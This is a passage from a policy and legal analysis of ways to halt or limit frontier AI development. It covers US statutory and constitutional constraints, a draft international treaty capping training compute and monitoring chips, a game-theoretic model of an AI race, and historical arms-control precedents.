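Even an agency with clear authority may be slow. White House review of a major proposed rule can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and review of the final version can take up to 90 more. An agency that had to lower a compute threshold every year could spend two thirds of each year on these steps alone. It would also have to explain its choices well enough to persuade a judge that they were not arbitrary. Mark recommends that Congress exempt AI rules from much of this procedure, and existing law already allows exceptions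 for emergencies and military matters.

### The existing powers

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys the laws that a president could use immediately. It concludes that thorough oversight, including tracking and licensing, would almost certainly need new legislation. It lists the Defense Production Act, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) among the more promising existing powers.

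The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put the government's orders ahead of other customers' and demand information from industry. President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their largest models. The act is meant to secure supplies for national defence, and both Mark and Rinehart doubt that it could stop a company from training or releasing a model. It might let the government claim computing capacity for its own projects, which would leave less for everyone else, but a court would probably notice if the real aim was to keep the capacity idle.

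Export controls apply more easily to a model's weights than to its use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit because giving them to a foreigner transfers the technology itself. A control on weights would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them, but it would shut out employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. If it stayed in force for years, it could slow American development considerably by depriving companies of foreign researchers, including some who work on safety.

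The June 2026 order also covered anyone abroad who typed a question into Anthropic's models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this hard to reconcile with the regulations, which apply to the "release" of technology or source code. A user sees a model's answers but not its weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can question a model many times and train a copy on its answers, a practice called distillation. But the regulations exclude object code from the relevant rule even though engineers can sometimes reverse-engineer it, so giving someone a slow and laborious way to obtain the technology does not seem to count as a release. The order also cited a rule on military intelligence in listed countries such as Russia and China, although the order itself covered foreigners from every country.

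Rozenshtein found the order's legal basis plausible on one reading. The regulations cover information needed to develop controlled items, and a model's answer about how to build a cyberweapon might qualify. That reading would justify controlling such answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them. No judge has decided whether the reading is correct. The customer, a legal technology company called Legion, dropped its suit once Anthropic's foreign users regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Congress has exempted export decisions from most ordinary court review, so a future president could issue a similar order with a fair chance of keeping it in force for a while.

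IEEPA is even weaker against an American company training a model in the United States. It covers transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the Berman Amendment bars the president from using it to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion argued that a model and its answers fall within this exception.

The president also has no general power to stop private industry in an emergency. In 1952 the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no law had authorised the seizure.

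### Fair procedure and equal treatment

The Fifth Amendment limits the federal government in nearly the same way that the Fourteenth limits the states. Neither amendment creates a right to invent things. Since the 1930s, courts have accepted almost any rational reason for restricting a business, so a company is unlikely to win by arguing that a halt is too harsh.

Companies have a better case if the government takes away something they already have. A licence holder usually has a right to notice and a hearing before losing the licence. How much procedure the government owes depends on what the company stands to lose, how likely officials are to make a mistake, and how much a fuller hearing would burden the public. In an emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as the Supreme Court allowed in a 1908 case about Chicago's seizure of rotten poultry. Mark expects officials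 to have similar latitude when an AI model poses an imminent danger, and advises Congress to specify when a developer acquires a right to its licence. Licences that expire regularly would give developers a weaker claim than permanent ones.

A law that stops every AI developer above a threshold avoids most due process problems, because courts have long held that general legislation does not require a hearing for each person it affects. The law must still be clear, particularly if people can go to prison for breaking it. The Sanders–Casar bill's loose definition of superintelligence would be vulnerable to a challenge for vagueness.

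Singling out one company is riskier. In 2000, an Illinois homeowner won the right to sue her village because it had demanded a 33-foot strip of her land before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. An AI company would likewise have to show that officials treated it differently from similar companies for no rational reason. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with cyber abilities comparable to Fable's, which is the kind of evidence a company would need for such a claim.

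Two rulings on Anthropic in 2026 show how much the government's motive matters. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains that the company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge in California held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing. The *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) points out that the Pentagon went on negotiating a contract with Anthropic immediately after applying the label, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

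In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* quotes the majority's view that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judges also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

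Both cases were about what the Pentagon buys, and a government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Even so, a company that had recently criticised the administration could cite the California ruling to challenge an order to stop training, while the government would cite the Washington ruling to argue that judges should defer to it on security. Both sides would have less to argue about under a law that applied to every large developer.

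### Compensation for stopped work

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. This requirement clearly applies to outright seizure. Senator Sanders has proposed taking half the stock of major AI companies, which a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) calls an obvious confiscation. Under a halt, the government would not take ownership of anything, so companies would have to argue that the halt damages their property so badly that it amounts to a seizure.

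A regulation that destroys all of a property's economic value can count as a taking automatically, although courts disagree about whether this rule extends beyond land. Otherwise, judges weigh how much value the owner has lost, whether the owner had good reason to expect to keep it, and what kind of government action caused the loss. A halt on new training would rarely destroy all of a property's value, because a data centre could still run existing models and the weights of those models would still earn money.

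Past Supreme Court rulings favour the government on whether it would have to compensate companies for a halt. In 1942 the government closed gold mines that it considered unnecessary to the war so that miners would move to other work. The owners sued for compensation, and in 1958 the Court refused it because the government had not taken the mines for itself. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Both measures were temporary, so a permanent ban would be somewhat easier to challenge. A company that had spent billions on a training run would have a stronger claim if the law stopped the run halfway. Congress could reduce that risk by letting existing runs finish or by paying for them.

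Requiring AI companies to disclose information may create more legal trouble than the halt itself. Musser's *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026) explains that AI companies protect their weights and methods mainly as trade secrets, which lose legal protection once they become public. The Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in 1984. In the only case of its kind, an appeals court later struck down an entire Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public. Musser suggests that the government give companies a way to claim compensation, which makes a court less likely to strike down the law, and that it avoid promising secrecy for information it may later need to publish. The simplest precaution for a halt is to let inspectors see the secrets without publishing them.

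### The measures most and least likely to survive

A temporary limit on training compute looks legally strongest if Congress enacts it, applies it to every developer and records its evidence of danger. The limit would not depend on the content of a model's output. The statute would settle most questions about agency power, and a fixed end date would weaken claims for compensation. Licensing by a new agency is also defensible, but the details of its design matter more because officials would make decisions about individual companies. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure for pausing a dangerous model's deployment, which would make a pause easier to defend in court and to the public.

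A pause that companies choose freely raises no First Amendment problem, but rivals who agree to pause could break competition law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they could agree not to compete on price because competition might endanger the public. AI companies could argue that a safety pause is different from price fixing, but they would be legally safer with an exemption from Congress.

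A ban on releasing model weights is moderately vulnerable to legal challenge, because courts have not decided how much of the weights' value is expressive. The most vulnerable measures are a general ban on publishing AI research, a presidential order halting all domestic training under existing law, and an order against one company that has quarrelled with the government. The last two could still stop work for weeks or months before a court ended them.

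## A treaty limiting frontier AI: duties, checking and exit

A halt under American law would not bind developers in China, so people who want to stop work on superintelligence usually want a treaty as well. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers at MIRI, the institute behind Mark's paper on constitutional law. It contains fifteen articles and explains the precedents for each. The researchers concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement and that many of its numbers are guesses.

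### Purpose and control

Members would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to stop anyone in their territory from doing so. Nobody knows which step would produce superintelligence, so members would also have to forbid work that brings it materially closer. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A court could hardly apply that test, but it would rarely need to, because the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

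The model for this article is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by the start of 1967 promised not to pass them on. All other members promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they kept access to civilian nuclear technology. A similar bargain suits AI fairly well, since members could keep using supervised chips that non-members could not buy. But the NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and it has stayed in force even though several others have acquired them. The drafters think one superintelligence anywhere would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their treaty would have to work without a single failure.

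They also cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for acting before anyone uses a weapon. That precedent is weaker, because states gave up little and are still allowed to develop the lasers.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council on which each has a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would manage inspections and propose changes to the limits. Scher and colleagues liken the council to the IAEA board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 member countries. Under this treaty, two countries could make amendments that bind France or India without their vote. The drafters expect other states to follow the two AI powers, and the council could admit more members. Even so, the ozone treaty gave developing countries much more say over new limits.

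### Limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by the number of computing operations they use. It measures small groups of chips against Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to two years |
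| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than two years |

Runs in the middle band could use only methods on an approved list. Companies could keep existing models in service but could not add more than 10²³ operations of training to them. The Technical Body could allow larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars. The treaty's upper limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, and training GPT-4 probably took about twenty times the treaty's limit.

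In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a precedent showing that rivals can agree on a numerical limit. But a limit on computing operations would be less direct than one on explosive yield, because the number of operations is only a proxy for what a model can do.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the drafters also cite, fits better because a ship's tonnage was a proxy for its fighting power. Britain, the United States, Japan and others scrapped dozens of large warships under it. They then competed in whatever the treaty left open, building heavy cruisers up to the permitted size. An AI treaty that limited only operations would encourage countries to compete in the same way. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the naval treaty lapsed two years later.

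### Finding and watching the chips

The treaty would require every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared, monitored facility, though companies could still own the chips. Scher and colleagues cite the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their long-range missiles and carried out hundreds of inspections.

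The comparison with missiles works for the largest data centres, which are big, give off a lot of heat and use a lot of power. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s. The comparison works less well for small clusters. Governments owned the missiles, which numbered in the thousands, but companies own millions of AI chips, and smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The draft gives members 120 days to register every covered cluster, but according to an appendix, the smallest ones are expected to take until the second year.

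New chips would be easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. The precedent for monitoring factories is a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years. The disputed status of Taiwan need not prevent such monitoring, since Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA despite being outside the NPT.

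Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to watch nuclear sites, but a seal only shows whether something has been opened or moved. A chip can switch from running a finished model to training a new one without being moved. The drafters suggest slowing the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a model does. If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, owners would have to switch them off. The draft also allows lighter physical inspection of military data centres, where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

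AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so a treaty signed today would have to control how people use some existing models as well as how they train new ones. In 2025, the drafters thought letting existing models run was safe because they doubted that those models could do much to advance AI research.

### Restrictions on research

The draft would restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and faster or more efficient chips. Part of this research would be prohibited, and members could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue.

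Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the treaty would fail without it. If training efficiency triples every year, then in a little over four years someone could legally use 16 H100s for a week, with no inspector present, to train a model that would have taken 10²⁴ operations at the start.

The precedents for this article are the least convincing. Secrecy under the Atomic Energy Act did not stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the biologists who met at Asilomar had paused most of their work for only seven months and wanted to resume it. American export controls on encryption, another cited precedent, did not stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. American courts might also strike down a general ban on publishing AI research.

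To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. They also point to a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. The same approach would work well for AI, because an unemployed researcher might otherwise join a secret project. Even with both measures, officials would miss a small group working on a new method that needed only ordinary computers.

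### Inspections on suspicion

A member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues model this on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its voting rule. The Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, whereas the draft treaty requires every council member to agree. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. This is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, under which the Soviet Union could have vetoed action on its own programme.

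The drafters expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites, as the superpowers did in several nuclear treaties, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Those precedents apply well to large buildings, but a government would have much more trouble proving from the outside that a rival had improved an algorithm.

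### Countries outside the agreement

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that did not join. The NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc all used similar trade controls. Such controls suit chips well because few companies can make the best ones and most countries could not replace the supply.

If sanctions failed and a country was about to build superintelligence, the draft would let members sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The drafters cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

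These cases show that governments will use force against a weapons programme, but not that doing so is lawful. The UN Charter permits self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and states disagree about how far it allows them to strike first. In 1981 the Security Council condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor. Members could agree among themselves not to retaliate, but they could not waive the rights of a country that had never joined. The threat of force is also far less credible against a nuclear power, which both countries on the Executive Council are.

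### Conditions for lifting the limits

Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last only while superintelligence remains too dangerous, and they suggest conditions for lifting it, including an established consensus that alignment methods work. But the draft text has unlimited duration and omits these conditions, so it is closer to a ban than to a moratorium.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) examined the ending provisions of eight agreements on weapons and the environment, counting the ozone treaties as one. None includes criteria for ending the whole agreement, though some have fixed terms and most explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. The lack of criteria is not very surprising, since most of the eight were meant to be permanent, and a ban on germ warfare needs no condition for lifting it. The temporary drilling ban in the Gulf of Mexico did include a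 condition for ending it, and that condition worked.

Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which loosens the limits, from a termination condition, which ends them. Under a compute limit, governments could relax the treaty in steps by raising the permitted number of operations. A good condition should be accurate, meaning that it tracks whether the danger has really fallen. It should be verifiable, so that everyone can tell when the parties have met it. It should also preserve sovereignty, because a state that sees no way out may cheat or refuse to join, and it should have a successful precedent. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and rates seven options:

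| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
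| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope. A council of experts might judge it, or the treaty might name a technical goal, such as a capable model that testers cannot trick into giving harmful answers. The rating for an absence of incidents seems too high. A period without incidents under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident.

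Finke recommends combining several of these options. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation drew up conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer of 1985, which committed states to research before they agreed on cuts. Finke would impose the AI limits from the start, because AI is developing much faster than ozone loss did.

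In a deadlock, Finke's plan would let a state end the limits by rejecting every condition and every extension, while the MIRI draft would let either the United States or China keep them in place forever. A government that mainly fears superintelligence should therefore prefer the MIRI draft, while one that mainly fears losing the benefits of AI would be safer with Finke's plan.

### Leaving the treaty

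The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules on exit. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 54, a state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no provision on exit, Article 56 bars a state from leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

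Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary out of a treaty to dam the Danube, although Hungary cited political upheaval and new environmental knowledge.

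Finke thinks an AI treaty might meet the test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That seems doubtful because the MIRI draft devotes whole articles to this danger, so its members could hardly call it unforeseen. A separate rule, Article 60, would help more, since it lets states suspend or end a treaty in some cases when another party seriously breaches it.

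Arms control treaties usually avoid these difficulties by including an exit clause. A member of the NPT may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many members do not accept that it left lawfully, and the United States treats it as in breach of the treaty.

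The dispute made little practical difference. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea did not disarm. It had built up its nuclear programme while a member of the treaty, then left when membership became inconvenient.

Scher and colleagues try to prevent this with a harsher clause. A departing state would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, destroy or hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. They found no precedent that went so far. The clause might work on a small country that imports its chips, but if the United States or China refused to comply, the other could do little to enforce it short of war.

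Finke would require only four months' notice to withdraw, roughly how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far. A longer notice period might leave members bound while a country outside the treaty caught up. Finke would include the exit clause only because a country able to build frontier AI might not join, and would drop it if all such countries did.

### Why rivals might agree

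Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to examine a common objection to a moratorium, that each country would do better by racing whatever its rival did. They argue that this depends on how much a state fears losing control of the technology. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

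In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so *W* = 1 means the winner takes everything. A state that wins by racing keeps control with probability *s*, and otherwise both states suffer damage *C*. The model uses *s* = 0.85, a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

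Suppose the rival pauses. Let *P* be a state's chance of winning if it pauses too, and *R* its higher chance if it races. The expected payoffs are:

- pausing: *P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *W*)
- racing: *R*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *R*)(1 − *W*)

Subtracting 1 − *W* from both leaves *PW* for pausing and *R*[*W* − (1 − *s*)(1 + *C*)] for racing. Pausing is therefore at least as good when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*/*R*)/(1 − *s*) − 1

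If two states are equally matched and the winner takes everything, *P* = 0.5 and *W* = 1. The speed gained by racing depends on how uncertain the technology is. With the low uncertainty in the paper's main example, *R* is about 0.82. The condition is then *C* ≥ (1 − 0.5/0.82)/0.15 − 1, or about 1.59 using unrounded values. So a state should match its rival's pause if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

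If the rival races, a state has much less reason to hold back, and the same method gives a threshold of about 8.9. Between these figures the best choice depends on what the other side does. With *C* = 4, a state's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| State races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

Between 1.6 and 8.9, both states do best if both pause, but neither wants to pause alone. Inspections would help most in this range, because each state mainly needs to know that the other has stopped. Below 1.6, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival had paused, so a treaty would need penalties as well. Above 8.9, each would pause without a treaty.

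The result changes if one state is ahead. A state with a 73 percent chance of winning would match a pause once *C* reached about 0.4, because it has less to gain by cutting corners, but the state behind would need a *C* of about 2.8.

The model overstates the value of a pause. It assumes that when both states pause, one of them still wins, without risk, but a real moratorium might last decades without a winner. If a mutual pause were worth no more than losing safely, the threshold for equal rivals would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7. The model also covers only two countries and a single decision.

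Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see the cost *C* as higher, citing expert statements, opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. These show growing worry, but none measures *C*, and President Trump revoked the order. The paper shows that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, but not that governments now believe the danger is great enough.

### Losing the ability to impose limits

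In August 2026 Peter Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, argued in *The Closing Window* that governments might eventually want such a treaty and find it too late to enforce one. The argument rests on four kinds of change:

| Change | Why it would weaken a treaty | Whether governments could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips spread to hidden sites and many small owners | Inspectors could not account for enough of them | With difficulty |
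| Training becomes much more efficient | Small, unmonitored clusters would be enough | Almost impossible |
| A company trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Governments would have to control who runs it | Almost impossible |
| Economies and armed forces come to depend on AI | Stopping would cost more and meet more resistance | With difficulty |

The strongest argument is for acting before a dangerous model exists. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Even a developer who deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government, because an ordinary training run creates copies on many machines, and any of them might have leaked.

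Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. After fourteen months of progress at the higher rate, a week of training on 16 H100s, which the draft would allow, would match a run at the draft's upper limit. Barnett adds that nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many or which model will be the first dangerous one. He recommends acting early because governments might not learn that they had passed the point of no return until afterwards. They could track chips, keep chipmaking in few countries, develop monitoring devices and exchange information with rivals without stopping AI development.

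Waiting has some advantages that the paper underrates. The MIRI draft estimates that secure monitoring built into chips, which would make inspections less intrusive, would take another two to five years to develop. A serious accident could also make governments much more willing to cooperate. Barnett counts a refusal to accept inspections as reversible, and leaders can change their minds faster than anyone can recall a published model. The measures he recommends are still worth considering for a government that is unsure about a treaty, because they keep the choice open. However, tracking every large group of chips gives the state a great deal of information about private companies.

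### The UN Security Council in September 2026

On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole.

Altman and Amodei proposed much narrower measures than the MIRI draft. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and a fast system for reporting incidents. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei proposed agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states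 to verify the abilities of frontier models. None of these proposals would cap training. The Polish report *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, from RMF24, adds that Amodei promised Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required.

The United States refused to discuss global control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", the administration's new name for AI. News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Kratsios wanted each country to make its own rules. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States led China "by a lot" and would encourage AI. In the self-interest model, a state with a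 clear lead is easier to persuade to pause than its rival, so the refusal suggests that the administration sees the risk as small compared with the prize, or doesn't trust China to stop.

China did not propose a halt either. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). He also urged countries to promote open-source models. If Barnett is right, that policy would make a later treaty harder to enforce.

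The meeting ended without an agreement, but Arab News reported that before Trump received the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, their governments had discussed a smaller step, notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Scher and colleagues include a similar step, secure channels between American and Chinese officials, in the second stage of a six-stage path to their treaty. Negotiations on training limits come in the third stage and the treaty itself in the fourth.

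## Whether the lessons carry over to frontier AI

Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for nearly every article of their draft treaty. Many people who want to restrain AI reason the same way: governments have given up dangerous technologies before, so they can do it again. Written out in full, this argument from precedent has four premises:

1. States, companies or scientists have restrained technologies that were valuable to them.
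2. Law or shared norms helped to cause that restraint.
3. Frontier AI resembles those technologies in the ways that made restraint possible.
4. Restraining frontier AI would do more good than harm.

The conclusion is that governments should use law to restrain frontier AI. The first three premises concern only whether restraint could work, so someone can accept them and still oppose a halt.

### What the history supports

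Most candidate cases of restraint prove unsound when examined, but the first premise requires only some sound ones. South Africa's nuclear disarmament and the EU's halt on approving genetically modified crops are enough. They show that restraint is possible, but they don't establish how often it happens.

Showing that law caused the restraint is harder, because governments often ban things they hardly want, such as blinding lasers. The best reply is that law can change what an actor wants, as the ozone treaty did for CFC makers. This reply is weaker when a government fears for its survival, as Russia's neighbours did when they left the landmine treaty.

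### Frontier AI against the weapons-ban criteria

The twelve criteria that Crootof assembled from past weapons bans offer one way to test how closely frontier AI resembles those cases. The result depends on what a ban would cover, because companies already sell frontier models but nobody has built superintelligence.

| A ban is more likely to succeed if | Models in use now | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
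| The weapon is ineffective | Against: they do useful work | Disputed: its owner might not control it |
| Other means achieve the same ends | Against: few tools are as flexible | Mixed: weaker AI could do part of the work |
| People understand its effects | Mixed: tests miss some abilities | Against: nobody has seen it |
| Earlier law covers something similar | Mixed: a few laws use compute thresholds | Mixed: the same laws cover some training |
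| It is unlikely to cause disruption | Against | Against |
| No armed force has adopted it | Against | In favour |
| It causes needless injury | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | Against: users can direct it | Disputed: it would be if nobody controlled it |
| It is notorious | In favour | In favour |
| Enough states are committed | Against | Against |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Against | Against: drafters disagree about the definition |
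| Others can identify violations | Mixed: large training runs are visible, small ones are not | Mixed, for the same reason |

Today's models do no better than autonomous weapons, which Crootof compared to crossbows and submarines.

Superintelligence scores somewhat better, mainly because no army would have to give up anything it already has. Much depends on whether anyone could control it. States would be very reluctant to give up a superintelligence that obeyed its owner, because it would be the most effective tool ever built, but one that disobeyed would endanger its own side, as poison gas can. Roussel and colleagues' self-interest model also depends on how much states fear losing control.

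Adding up the scores would suggest false precision, especially because the criteria come from weapons and most uses of AI are peaceful. A low score does not rule out lesser limits, such as those states accepted on nuclear weapons.

### Profit, ownership and public opinion

Maas's essay in Verfassungsblog names three features that helped individual actors hold back: a long, unprofitable development path, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. In 2022, Maas judged all three absent or weaker for AI.

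One of the abandoned projects in Maas's survey was an early attempt at AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended its ten-year Strategic Computing Initiative, which was meant to develop "machines that think". The agency moved the money to more practical computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. DARPA could end the programme because it funded the work and no large industry depended on the results.

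AI companies now sell each generation of models while they develop the next, so halting development would reduce their current income as well as their hoped-for future income. The loss would be smaller if every competitor stopped at once, because they could all keep selling their existing models. No single institution controls frontier AI development. The White House Accord has only six corporate signatories, which makes talks among them practical, but each still has to worry about the others and about Chinese developers.

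The votes against data centres and the bills against superintelligence suggest that public aversion has changed the most since 2022, although much of the opposition to data centres has little to do with AI itself.

Some of AI's features affect whether governments could enforce a limit, and others affect whether they would want one. The concentrated chip supply and the small number of leading developers would make a limit easier to enforce, but they don't give governments a reason to adopt one. Public concern is the main pressure towards restraint, while profits, rivalry and AI's general usefulness reduce the desire for a limit. A country that gives up germ weapons loses a weapon, whereas one that stops improving AI may also lose new medicines and better software. Rapid progress makes a limit harder to adopt and enforce, because negotiators have less time to agree and a compute threshold goes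 out of date sooner.

Frontier AI therefore looks like a technology that the United States and China could restrain together but do not currently want to. Maas responds to such pessimism by arguing that past restraint, though imperfect, was more common than self-interest would predict and than people at the time often expected. That is a good reason not to treat a poor score as proof that restraint will fail, but it does not show that states will restrain frontier AI despite its poor score.

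### The nuclear analogy and the Baruch Plan

Nuclear weapons are among the most common comparisons in writing about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI. It excludes works that made no recommendations, so it probably under-represents people who think the comparison is useless.

Several of these works discuss the Baruch Plan, which the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. The plan would have put atomic energy under an international authority that controlled the raw materials and carried out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, wanted the United States to disarm first. It abstained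 when the UN's atomic energy commission voted that December, and the plan never took effect.

Scholars draw opposite advice from this failure. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe emphasise that the shock of the bomb made radical proposals respectable between 1944 and 1951. This suggests that governments should have an ambitious plan ready for the next crisis and act while the shock is fresh. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea of international control for new technologies. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union refused because the plan would have preserved American dominance. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other, and a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability requires. On this reading, a proposal made before rivals are ready will fail even in the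 aftermath of a crisis.

One failed plan is not enough evidence to tell which reading is right, but both are useful for judging the MIRI draft. The draft gives the United States and China equal vetoes, which avoids the Soviet objection in China's case. Countries without a veto could still complain, as the Soviet Union did, that others had written the rules to protect their own lead.

Nuclear history is less encouraging about secrecy. Before the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret. Grace, another author in the review, finds that his effort had limited or ambiguous success at best. Ord points to the Soviet spies inside the wartime bomb project and concludes that ideas would leak from a secret AI project at a similar rate. If so, restricting publication would not slow rivals for long, and a company could not count on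 a secret lead to allow time for safety work.

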